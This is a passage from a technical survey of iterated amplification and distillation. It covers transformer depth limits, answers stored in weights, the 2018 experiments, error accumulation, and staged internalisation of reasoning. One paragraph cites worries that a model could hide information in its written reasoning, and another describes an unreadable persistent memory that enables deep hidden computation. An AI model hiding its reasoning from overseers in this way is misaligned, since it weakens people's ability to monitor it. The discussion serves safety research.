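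Sanford and colleagues give evidence that no other shortcut is much better. They show that a transformer can simulate a group of computers with limited memory that exchange messages, with roughly one exchange per layer, and that such a group can also simulate a transformer. A widely used conjecture holds that for these computers to tell a single ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points, the number of exchanges must grow at least in proportion to log N. If the conjecture is right, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k in a transformer whose width stays sufficiently below k.

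A decoder can take a shortcut on the lookups because every position can prepare its jumps before the sequence ends. In the timetable task, the choices that determine each jump come last, so earlier positions cannot prepare the jumps. Two questions with equally deep trees can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for the student, depending on whether the information for the later steps is available early.

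### Assumptions and network size

The main results rest on different assumptions.

| Result | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One pass at constant precision lies in AC⁰ | Li and colleagues | Proved |
| A constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit | He and colleagues | Proved |
| No fixed depth is enough for the A₅ word problem | He and colleagues | Assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| L decoder layers cannot apply L functions in sequence without polynomial width | Chen and colleagues | Proved |
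| k lookups need only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers | Sanford and colleagues | Proved |
| k lookups need a number of layers proportional to log k | Sanford and colleagues | Assumes the conjecture about rings |

To show that the A₅ ceiling falls to the level of guessing for all sufficiently long words, He and colleagues use a slightly stronger assumption than the usual one. Under the usual assumption, the bound holds for infinitely many lengths but might fail at others.

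One case of growing rounds requires no conjecture. The parity problem is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. H can split the string in half, ask for the parity of each half and combine the answers, so the tree again has about log n levels. Using established results about AC⁰, He and colleagues show that a fixed-depth network with constant precision cannot do noticeably better than guessing on long enough strings. With about log n bits of precision, the network can count the ones, so this limit no longer applies. Real networks store numbers with a fixed 16 or 32 bits, but Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough to learn parity at the lengths they tested.

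That gap between theorem and practice arises because the theorems describe what happens as questions grow without limit. The length at which a bound starts to matter can depend on the network's depth and size, and none of the theorems gives a length at which a particular 60-layer student must fail. On A₅, if each layer merged neighbouring pairs of results, 60 layers could handle words of 2⁶⁰ permutations, more than 10¹⁸. Even if each round took two layers, as in the earlier favourable example, the student would last for 29 rounds and handle words of more than 500 million permutations. Memory and prompt length would probably limit such a student long before the theorem did.

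The theorems are also about which weights exist, and training may fail to find them. He and colleagues tested this with a group of 60 elements whose word problem has a ceiling of 1. Without a chain of thought, their four-layer networks answered only a quarter of the questions correctly on words of 128 elements. This was because training found the part of the answer that depends on counting but missed the shallow circuit for the rest.

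## Keeping earlier answers in the weights

Besides finding shortcuts, a student can keep up with its teachers by storing answers from earlier rounds. Training is a long series of updates, each starting from the weights the last one left, so it is a far deeper computation than any single pass, and its results stay in the weights. This is the best reply to the doubt about depth because it explains how a network could give an answer in one pass that took a very deep tree to find.

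Stored answers cannot help a student with long random words in A₅. But many questions are about a fixed, finite body of facts, and a large enough table can hold the answers to those.

### A table that fills up round by round

Christiano and colleagues compare their method with dynamic programming, with a neural network in place of the lookup table. Dynamic programming solves a problem with overlapping parts by starting with the smallest subproblems, storing each result in a table, and looking it up whenever a larger subproblem needs it. Each new entry takes only a short calculation, however long the chain of earlier entries it depends on.

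For example, suppose a country has 1,000 towns, each with one signpost pointing to another town, and the signposts never change. The task is to find where a traveller ends up after following the signposts for a given number of legs from a given town. In the first round, H reads the signposts, and the student memorises where each one leads. In the second round, H asks where one leg leads from town x, gets the answer y, and asks where one leg leads from y. The student memorises the 1,000 two-leg answers. The third round covers four legs in the same way, and the eleventh covers 1,024.

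| Round | Legs | New answers to store | Serial depth of the unrolled tree | Lookups in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,000 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 2,047 | 1 |

The one-level argument holds in this case. Each round gives the student another 1,000 answers to store, but looking one up takes no more steps than before. The serial work happened during training, as each round built on the one before. The rounds are a way to produce the 1,024-leg answers with little compute.

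This student has learned only the distances that the rounds happened to cover. Storing every distance from one leg to 1,024 would take 1,024,000 entries. The student could instead keep the eleven small tables, which have 11,000 entries in total, and combine them. A journey of 1,023 legs would then take ten lookups in a row, the first covering 512 legs, the next 256, and so on down to one. Keeping only the small tables therefore saves storage but requires more layers, because the student has to do these lookups in a single pass.

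Storing earlier answers works only if the same subquestions keep coming up and the weights have room for the answers. Unless the student stores every combination, it must also be able to link several stored answers within one pass. The stored answers must also stay correct. If one signpost changes, every longer route through that town may be wrong until each round has corrected its table using the previous round's corrected table.

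### How measures of depth treat stored results

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a language model with a memory that persists between queries and that people cannot read. The model can read an item, process it further and write the result back, so the computation behind an item can keep growing. They conclude that the number of layers, the width of the network and the length of the text do not limit the depth of this computation. The number of writes to the memory would limit it, but they expect that limit to be too high to offer any assurance.

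The student's weights work much like such a memory. In each round, H retrieves old answers by asking subquestions, and training stores new ones. In the signpost example, eleven rounds are enough for a single lookup to return the result of a 2,047-step chain.

Sheffield and colleagues leave training out of their measure of depth. Taken literally, their definition would give every model an enormous depth, because training carries information from a network's output back to its earlier layers. They treat training as an outer process run by the developer, even if it continues between uses after release. They do count weight updates a model makes while working on an answer, and memories made of stored internal states. By this convention, rounds of amplification add no depth to the student.

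Leaving training out of the count gives the depth available for a question the student hasn't seen before, while counting the writes to the weights shows how much reasoning could have gone into an answer it has already stored.

Sheffield and colleagues also raise the possibility that a shallow model could learn skills from a deeper one that it could not have developed alone. They do not test this experimentally. They worry most that a model could learn to hide information in its written reasoning, and they suggest that developers disclose when they distil from deeper models. Under their definition, a shallow copy cannot stand in for a deeper model just because it gets the same benchmark scores. A student could likewise match its teacher on every test question by remembering the answers, yet be too shallow to carry out the teacher's procedure on other questions.

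### Fixed facts and fresh instances

A student can't rely on stored answers for the random permutations in the 2018 experiments, because 64 items can be arranged in 64!, or about 10^89, ways. If it had trained on 100 million permutations, the chance that a new one was among them would be about one in 10^81. A larger network couldn't store them all either. Sheffield and colleagues allow up to 10^26 gates in the circuits they use to measure depth, which they think is about a million times more than current frontier models need. A table of all the permutations would exceed that limit by a factor of about 10^63.

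The 2018 training starts with eight items, which have only 40,320 permutations, so a network could store answers about all of them. With 16 items, there are about 21 trillion permutations. Success on small problems can therefore come from memory and is weak evidence about large ones.

Most practical questions mix the two kinds. Christiano and colleagues sketch how H might compare two designs for a public transit system. Some subquestions, such as the interest rate on borrowed money or the cost of comparable projects, would come up for many designs, and a student could learn the answers in advance. Others, such as which groups of passengers a particular route would serve badly, depend on the two designs.

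The student can still store a procedure that applies to fresh instances. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a model's written reasoning goes into rediscovering procedures that many tasks share. An AI coding agent studied records of 35 to 50 training tasks in each of four domains and wrote a short set of rules for each domain. Adding these rules to the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning mode off, raised its success rate in a text simulation of household chores from 57% to 79%, above the 71% it reached with reasoning. On customer support for a telecom company, the rules raised its success rate from 19% to 33%, below the 45% it reached with reasoning.

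Singh and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to long chains of dependencies that differ from case to case. With a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the rules did as well as reasoning on the telecom tasks, at 93%, so the size of the gap also depends on the model. The rules were in the prompt instead of the weights, and the models still took many steps per task. The experiment shows that much of the useful knowledge recurs, but it does not test whether a single pass could apply it.

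Even with a fixed set of facts, the answers that combine them can exceed what the network can store. A table of 1,024,000 signpost answers needs about ten bits per entry, or about 640,000 16-bit weights with no wasted capacity, which is small by current standards. But if the facts link 10,000 people, places and works through 30 relations, such as "director" or "birthplace", there are up to 300,000 single facts, nine million questions that combine two relations, 8.1 billion that combine four and 7.3 trillion that combine six. The true numbers would be lower because not every relation applies to every item, but they would still multiply with each added step. Beyond a few steps, the student would have to store the single facts and combine them when asked a question.

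### Linking stored facts in one pass

Researchers test this ability by asking questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" and requiring an immediate answer. The model has to recall who the spouse is and use that to recall the city, without writing down the name. Researchers call this latent two-hop reasoning.

A correct answer does not prove that the model linked separate facts, because its training text may have contained the combined fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training. In iterated amplification, a stored combined fact would count as a success, because each round puts such facts into the weights. The tests are relevant to combinations that no round has covered.

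Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts to rule out memorised combinations. They trained four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question combining the two facts, with its answer. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on the combined questions for those 243 pairs.

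A round of amplification could overcome this failure. The teacher would write down that Russ's spouse is Hay and then ask where Hay was born, and the student would learn the combined answer directly. But after training on 450 combined answers, these models still had not learned to link the facts in the remaining pairs. If a student behaves the same way, it has to store every combined answer separately, and the number of answers grows as in the example with 30 relations.

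One possible cause is that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. A forward pass goes through the layers only once, so the model must retrieve the spouse in an earlier layer than the city. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so this cannot explain a complete failure. They also trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at chance.

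Accuracy rose above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document, perhaps because the model could then learn a direct association between Russ and Showing. It also rose when only one fact was invented. In that experiment, Llama 3 8B learned, for instance, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and had to name Scala's creator. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the questions that required both. It would have answered about 65% if it had linked every pair of facts it knew.

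Balesni and colleagues suspect that the fault is in how the network represents the middle item. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output "Hay", but the second lookup needs Hay as an input. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found evidence for this by teaching altered facts, such as a person's new citizenship, to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Shi then asked 213 questions that required a second fact, such as who that country's head of state was. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 30% correctly, compared with 51–54% for the same kind of question about their original knowledge.

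Shi then replaced the model's internal state at the middle item with the original model's state when reading that item's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, this raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. The second lookup therefore already worked, but the new fact was in a form that it could not use. Training the models to produce the usable form raised accuracy on the 213 questions to 62–71%. The result fits earlier studies, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, in which a model found the middle item correctly but its higher layers often did not use it.

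Distillation in iterated amplification trains on question-answer pairs, much as ordinary fine-tuning does. The student might therefore be able to give an answer it learned in one round whenever H asks for it, but its later layers might not be able to use that answer in the next round. Shi's method suggests that better training could correct much of this without adding layers. But his experiments involve only two lookups, and in Qwen2.5-7B the second lookup kept reading the middle item until layer 24 of 28. That would leave little room for a third lookup, unless training on longer chains led the network to finish each one in earlier layers.

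Longer chains are much harder for current models. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions that chain real facts, such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born. They tested each model only on chains where it knew every fact, and they removed chains with a direct link that would let a model skip a step. With reasoning switched off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37–64% of questions that combined two facts, at most 12% of those that combined four, and 2–6% of those that combined six. If each added link had worked 64% of the time, the best model would have answered about 26% of the four-fact questions, rather than 12% or less.

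When the prompt supplied the facts, the same models correctly answered every two-fact question and at least 94% of three-fact ones. They therefore have enough layers to link two or three facts, so a shortage of layers alone cannot explain their low scores when they answered from memory. Detkov and colleagues found that even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell on longer chains, to between 4% and 29% for six facts.

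## The 2018 experiments with iterated amplification

The experiments by Christiano and colleagues are the most direct evidence on whether a student can keep absorbing one level of decomposition after another. Each problem came with new random data, so the student mostly had to compute its answers in its layers.

### Five tasks and a scripted overseer

In each task, the student receives a set of facts, called the context, and a question about it. The context might be the links in a network, for example. The overseer H is a short program instead of a person. H never sees the whole context. It can look up single facts, and these lookups are always correct. It sends every other subquestion to the student.

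| Task | Context at full size | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of 64 items | Where does x end up after k applications, for k from 2 to 63? | Ask for half the applications, then for the same number again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions such as x := 3 or x := f(y, z), and a table for f | What is the value of x? | Ask for y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
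| Union find | 64 points in eight separate trees, each with one labelled point | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value for each six-bit string | What is the total for the strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0 and with 1, then add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

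The student runs its six context layers once per context and its three question layers once per question. Reusing the context layers' output across questions made training about ten times faster. Each training run used 100,000 to 200,000 batches of 50 contexts, or five to ten million contexts.

Training began with problems of size 8 and ended with problems of size 64. At any point, half of the problems had the largest size reached so far and the rest were mostly smaller. In permutation powering, the size is the number of items, while the exponent k covered the whole range from 2 to 63 throughout training, so this schedule did not introduce the levels of decomposition one by one.

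### Comparison with training on true answers

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network on correct answers using supervised learning. Amplification needed modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The extra computation went into running the teacher, although training used each of its answers about ten times. They present accuracy as learning curves instead of final percentages, and conclude that amplification solved all five tasks effectively.

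Amplification needed much less supervision than supervised learning, using at most 24,000 calls to H instead of tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, because modelling a person is harder than modelling a short program.

The comparison limits what the experiments can show about depth. If a network learns a task from correct answers, then some set of weights produces those answers in one pass. Amplification produced weights that worked about as well, without using the correct answers. The training signal therefore succeeded, but on tasks that a nine-layer network could already learn. OpenAI described the tasks as having direct algorithmic solutions "which we pretend we don't know".

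A test of depth would need a task that the teacher can do but a directly trained student can't. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, suggest multiplication of large whole numbers as a case where the method could easily fail. A small, simple network cannot learn to multiply them in one call, even when trained on correct answers. Amplification would generally make learning harder, because the network would train on its own answers. They add that no type of model can in general distil an exponentially large tree of calls into a single call.

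### Student and teacher at each level

An appendix to the 2018 paper shows how the student learned permutation powering. It groups the questions by the number of times H has to halve the exponent, and plots the accuracy of the student and the teacher separately for each group.

| Exponent k | Halvings down to a single lookup |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 |
| 4–7 | 2 |
| 8–15 | 3 |
| 16–31 | 4 |
| 32–63 | 5 |

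The teacher quickly reached full accuracy on squares and cubes, which H can work out from single lookups without the student's help. Accuracy on larger exponents rose later. The one-level argument predicts this order, because the teacher cannot answer reliably for eight applications until its helpers can answer for four.

At every level, the student was less accurate than the teacher it imitated. The teacher was also slightly less accurate at each level than the student was one level below, because it relied on several of the student's answers all being correct. For example, if the student were right 98% of the time for four applications, a teacher that relied on two independent answers would be right about 96% of the time for eight.

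The appendix therefore shows the student following its teacher through five levels, perhaps because the network's nine layers are enough for five levels.

### A shortcut for repeated permutations

H can look up only one fact at a time. When its answer for k = 63 is broken down into single facts, it takes 63 lookups in a row. The student reads all 64 facts at once, so it can work out where several steps lead from every item before it reads the question.

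The following construction illustrates one way to do this, though Christiano and colleagues did not examine what their network had learned. Suppose the position for each item x stores jumps, which record where x ends up after certain numbers of applications. In each layer, the position for x reads from the position of an item that one of its jumps lands on and copies some of the jumps stored there.

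| Context layer | Looks at the item reached after | Copies jumps of | Gains jumps of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 application | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 and 16 | 24 and 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 8, 16 and 24 | 40, 48 and 56 |

After six layers, each position has the destinations of 14 jumps, which are the jumps of 1 to 7 and of the multiples of 8 up to 56. The experiments wrote each item as a pair of symbols from a set of eight, so a simple code needs 16 numbers per destination, or 224 of the 512 numbers available at each position.

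The exponent is then split into k = 8a + b, where a and b are between 0 and 7. For k = 45, both are 5. One question layer looks up where x is after 40 applications, and the next looks up where that item is after five more. If a or b is 0, the network skips that lookup. Every exponent up to 63 therefore needs at most two lookups, which leaves one question layer over.

This shortcut uses the same repeated doubling as the general theorem on k lookups. It also makes the later rounds easy in terms of depth, because jumps for large exponents are made up of jumps the network can already use for small ones.

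This method would work for one more round than the 2018 experiment ran. If the sixth layer also copied the jump of 32, each position would have a jump of 64, and the spare question layer could use it to reach any exponent up to 127. The method would fail in the following round, with exponents up to 255, because six layers of doubling cannot produce a jump longer than 64, so three lookups cover at most 192 applications. A different shortcut might still work for larger exponents. Every item returns to its starting place within 64 applications, so a network that computed the length of an item's cycle could subtract whole cycles from k.

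### The other four tasks

Among the other tasks, wildcard search needs the least depth. H's tree has six levels when all six bits are blank, but the total depends only on how many matching strings have each value, so a layer or two can pick out the matching strings and count them.

Union find has a shortcut based on doubling. If each position keeps a list of the points it can reach, then in each layer it can add everything those points can reach, which roughly doubles the distance covered. Six doublings cover paths of up to 64 links, which is enough for any path in a tree with fewer than 64 points, so at this size the context layers could in principle find every label.

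The same approach works for the shortest path, although the network must also track distances. The shortest route from x to y through a middle point consists of two shorter routes, so the network can build long routes by joining short ones. Most routes are short because each point has two outgoing links on average, so the number of points within reach roughly doubles with each step at first. Six steps could reach about 64 points if none repeated.

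The sequential assignments task comes closest to testing depth. The first eight variables are constants, and each later one applies a function f to two random earlier variables, y and z. The function is random and comes with the context, so the network cannot learn it in advance. A network that evaluates one level of definitions at a time would probably need two layers per level, one to collect the values of y and z and another to look up f. Six context layers would cover three levels, and the three question layers would add a fourth.

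Because the definitions are random, each refers on average to variables about halfway back in the list, so a single chain of references from the 64th variable reaches the constants in about three steps. But each variable has two inputs, and the number of levels it takes depends on the longer branch. By a rough calculation, the last variables take five or six levels, and about half of all 64 take three or fewer. The network could therefore answer most questions level by level, but would need some further shortcut for the rest.

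No shallow method is known for arbitrary definitions, because evaluating them is as hard as evaluating arbitrary Boolean circuits. If each variable depended on the one before it, 64 definitions would form a chain of up to 56 levels. Christiano and colleagues did not test such chains. Four of the five tasks therefore have shallow solutions at the sizes they used, and the fifth has shallow solutions for most of the questions they asked.

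### Errors that accumulate over rounds

Amplification can also fail, regardless of depth, because the student learns from answers its predecessors helped produce, and their mistakes can become part of its training data.

Suppose that a teacher needs two correct answers from the student, that mistakes are independent, and that distillation adds a fresh error with probability e in each round. Let p(r) be the probability that the student is right after r rounds. Single lookups are always right, so p(0) = 1. Then

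p(r) = (1 − e) p(r − 1)²

and therefore

p(r) = (1 − e)^(2^r − 1).

If e is 1%, the student is right 73% of the time after the five rounds needed for exponents up to 63, 53% of the time (0.99⁶³) after six, and almost never after ten. Its accuracy would fall this way even though it had enough layers in every round and agreed with its current teacher 99% of the time.

The permutation task is especially vulnerable to such errors. A permutation never sends two items to the same place, so if the first helper returns the wrong item, the final result will also be wrong unless the second helper makes a mistake that happens to correct it. In the shortest-path task, H catches some errors by checking that the suggested first step is directly linked to x. If it is not, H returns a question mark instead of a number.

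Iterated amplification can fail because errors accumulate or because the student lacks depth. In the first case, the student copies its teacher well, but the teacher's answers become less accurate, and a network trained on true answers does much better. In the second, the student stays behind its teacher, and training on true answers does not help either.

Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of the first pattern. Accuracy fell slightly from level to level, but amplification came close to supervised learning. A constant, uncorrected error rate of 1% would have left it much further behind on the highest exponents. To be right 85% of the time after five rounds, the student could add an error only about 0.5% of the time in each round.

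The schedule for making problems larger could not have ruled out accumulated errors by itself, because it required the student to match 85% of the teacher's answers in its training data. With e at 1%, the student would easily meet this requirement while getting more than a quarter of the hardest questions wrong. The comparison with supervised learning is therefore better evidence that errors stayed under control.

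One likely reason is that the rounds overlapped. The student kept practising small exponents while it learned large ones, so mistakes at the lower levels could become rarer and the teacher's later answers improve. If the error rate fell to 0.1% at every level, the student would be right 97% of the time on the highest exponents.

Training can also filter out some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, with its wrong answers spread evenly over the other 63 items. Each wrong answer then appears about 0.16% of the time, compared with 90% for the right one. A student that learns the most likely answer would be more accurate than its teacher. Training can't filter out a mistake the teacher makes every time, because the mistake then looks like part of the rule.

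### Reruns and related experiments

Richard Möhn tested a small version of the 2018 system, using code that William Saunders had adapted from the original. He introduced failures into the overseer's work and measured how often the student failed. In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, he reports that the student became more reliable than the teacher that trained it. This supports the idea that distillation can remove some errors as well as add them.

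This result differs from the one in the 2018 appendix, where the student was always less accurate than its teacher. The two results are compatible because Möhn added faults that a student could learn to ignore. He cautions that his small experiments yielded few insights and that his own mistakes made some of the other results useless. The experiments also used easy tasks, so they do not test whether the student runs out of depth.

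Little else has been published. When Evans and colleagues reviewed the method in July 2019, the 2018 paper was the only one that had implemented it. No one appears to have independently replicated all five tasks at full size since. The adapted code has an option to use a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, as the student. This would allow a direct comparison between a student with fixed depth and one that can run for longer on harder questions.

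Later experiments on addition provide better evidence about errors over many rounds. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) describes a language model with 582 million parameters that learned from examples of up to six digits and then trained on its own answers. After 22 steps, it could add numbers of up to 29 digits with over 98% accuracy. If each step relied on one answer from the step before, an uncorrected error rate of 1% per step would have reduced accuracy to about 80%. The method limited errors by checking answers for consistency before adding them to the training data. Without these checks, accuracy collapsed within a few steps.

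*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar collapse, in which mistakes on n-digit numbers spread to numbers with n + 1 digits. With simulated errors, the model tolerated mistakes up to a certain point, beyond which its accuracy crashed. The formula for independent errors predicts a steadier decline. It leaves out the student's ability to ignore some bad examples and the damage that too many can do to the rule it is learning.

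These experiments do not settle the question of depth, because addition has shallow solutions, but they show that 22 rounds of training on a model's own answers can work if something keeps the answers accurate. Evans and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which the system uses the slower teacher whenever the student is likely to be wrong. This could prevent a weak student from spoiling the next round's data, but the system would not answer every question in one pass.

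The order of training also matters because a shortcut can be hard to find. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* gives a theoretical reason for this difficulty. For a related task that combines k permutations, a transformer needs a number of layers proportional only to log k. But a broad class of learning methods, used to model ordinary gradient-based training, needs either an amount of computation or a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. By starting with easier questions, amplification could help a student find a shortcut that it would miss if trained only on the hardest questions, provided the shortcut fits in its layers.

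## Experiments that train out reasoning steps in stages

Researchers have tested whether gradual training helps a network of fixed size find such shortcuts. In some experiments, each stage deletes a little more of the model's written reasoning, so the model has to do slightly more in each forward pass. In others, each stage uses slightly harder questions. None of these experiments uses an overseer, but their stages resemble rounds of amplification because a model that can already do most of a task learns to do a little more of it.

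### Removing written steps a few at a time

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) introduced Stepwise Internalization in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. The method starts with a language model trained to write out its working, then deletes the working from the training examples a few tokens at a time.

Their example is 12 × 34, which a person might work out as 48 + 360 = 408. The training data writes every number with its lowest digit first, so the working is 84 + 063 and the answer is 804. The model first learns to write all six tokens of working before the answer. Training then removes one token per stage from the left, starting with the 8, the 4 and the plus sign. After the third removal, the model writes only 063 before the answer and must add it to a 48 that it never wrote down. After six removals, it writes the answer directly after the question.

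In the multiplication experiments, the schedule removed eight tokens per epoch (one run through the training data). The working for multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens (nine partial products, seven running totals and the symbols between them), so deleting it all takes about 31 epochs. Because the correct working and answers come from outside the model at every stage, errors can't build up in the training data as they can in iterated amplification.

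The table gives the percentage of final answers that were exactly right. Direct training means training the same model on questions and answers alone. GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems.

| Task | Model | Direct training | Staged removal | Written working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
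| 7-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers. Without added layers, it went from solving no nine-digit multiplication problems to solving nearly all of them, and it answered 11 times faster than when it wrote out the working.

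However, the multiplication results overstate how much fits into one pass. The product of two nine-digit numbers has 17 or 18 digits, and the model writes them one per pass, reading the earlier digits each time. The answer to a GSM8K problem is usually a single short number, so the model must do nearly all the work before its first answer token. On those problems, staged removal closed 43% to 67% of the gap between direct training and written working for three of the models, but only 7% for Phi-3. Word problems also differ from multiplication in other ways, so the number of passes may not be the only reason for the weaker results.

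### Why 12 layers can be enough for multiplication

Deng and colleagues point out that 12 layers are far fewer than the steps in the working for nine-digit multiplication. But the length of the working is a poor guide to how many steps must be done in sequence. The nine partial products do not depend on one another. The running totals form a chain only because the written method adds one row at a time, and a network could add all the rows at once. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so a shallow method exists for numbers of any length.

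Multiplication is difficult for a network because most digits of the answer depend on many digits of the question. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, for example, the thousands digit depends on four pairs of digits whose products fall in its column and on carries from six pairs in lower columns. A network that uses only some of these pairs will usually get the digit wrong.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examines a model that multiplies without writing its steps, though its training had included them. The model had learned to combine the distant digits that each answer digit requires. The paper concludes that standard training on next-token prediction does not encourage a transformer to find these long-range dependencies. In a simple example from the paper, building a suitable bias into the training removes the problem.

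Extra layers did not solve this problem for direct training. The 36-layer GPT-2 Large, trained directly, got only 34% of four-digit products and 1% of five-digit products right. With staged removal, a 12-layer model got 95% of the five-digit products right.

Staged removal eventually failed on 11-digit multiplication, which GPT-2 Small could not learn to do without writing out some of the steps. A version that kept some steps was right more than 70% of the time and ran four times as fast as the version that wrote out all of them. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's limited capacity, but they also cite earlier work by Shen and colleagues, who used a mix of shorter and longer problems to train a GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. That method was specific to arithmetic, but it suggests that the model's 12 layers were enough for 11-digit multiplication.

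### Removing all the steps at once

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to remove all the working at once, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*. They started with a teacher model that wrote out its working. They recorded one internal state from each of its layers, taking the states from later tokens of the working at higher layers. A second network then learned to predict these states from the question alone, and a student learned to turn the states into an answer. Finally, the researchers trained the two networks together.

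On five-digit multiplication, this system got 10% of the answers right with 12-layer networks and 96% with 24-layer networks. The researchers suggested that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. Staged removal later reached 95% with 12 layers, so 12 layers were enough and the earlier training method had caused the low score. A likely reason, noted in the 2024 paper, is that the older method packed the reasoning into the states at a single position, while staged removal lets the model spread it over all the positions of the question.

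If performance improves when layers are added, that is therefore weak evidence that the smaller network was too shallow. Similarly, a student staying behind its teacher in iterated amplification is weak evidence that the student is too shallow.

The speed of removal mattered too. On seven-digit multiplication, training failed when the schedule removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight. Training also required resetting the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, each time more tokens were removed, and occasionally removing a few tokens ahead of schedule so the next stage was not entirely new. When either of these steps was left out, accuracy fell to zero partway through and did not fully recover. Even with both, one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting conditions failed.

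Deleting the reasoning steps from the end instead of the beginning gave much worse results. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones and the model has only a few positions left to carry them out. Like deletion from the beginning, iterated amplification starts with the steps that don't depend on any others.

*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to more recent models. It uses two copies of the same model, either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B. The teacher copy has some fraction of a reasoning trace in its prompt, and the student copy has only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The researchers trained separately for each fraction instead of raising it in stages.

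On GSM8K, a 4B student trained to work without any of the reasoning trace answered about 92% of problems correctly, compared with 94% for the teacher and 86% for the same model before training. Its solutions still averaged nearly 300 tokens, compared with about 260 before training, so it could still do much of its reasoning in the text it wrote rather than within its layers.

The second task was graph colouring, in which the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Students that kept 30% to 70% of the reasoning did better than the teacher, but removing all of it reduced accuracy to 12%, below the untrained student's 29%. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that full internalisation is not feasible for this task, but one of their own comparisons weakens that conclusion. When they trained the 4B model directly on the teacher's solutions, without the reasoning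 trace, it coloured 89% of new graphs correctly while writing only 68 tokens. However, it did much worse on two sets of harder graphs that needed six colours, where it was right 11% and 26% of the time, compared with 45% and 62% for the teacher.

These results support the conclusion that staged training can reach solutions that direct training misses. The same 12-layer network got almost no five-digit products right with direct training and 95% right with staged training. Part of the gain may come from extra information, because the model sees correct working during staged removal but not during direct training. But the gradual schedule also contributed, since the one-shot method used the working too and failed with 12 layers, and removing tokens twice as fast made training fail on the same data.

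### Making the questions harder

The student in iterated amplification never sees the reasoning steps, so experiments that make the questions harder match it more closely than experiments that remove steps.

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, a transformer with six layers and 14 million parameters first learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits from two million correct examples. It then answered 50,000 problems one digit longer, and its answers were added to the training data for the next round. The model had no helpers, so each round relied on its ability to solve problems slightly longer than those it had trained on. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on 100-digit numbers after about 84 rounds. The same approach extended copying and reversing strings from 10 symbols to more than 120.

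Unlike the previous two tasks, multiplication with written steps and finding routes through mazes required checking the model's answers, because its errors otherwise built up. The researchers filtered the answers by length and by majority vote among several models or attempts. They also found that later rounds could take larger steps in difficulty.

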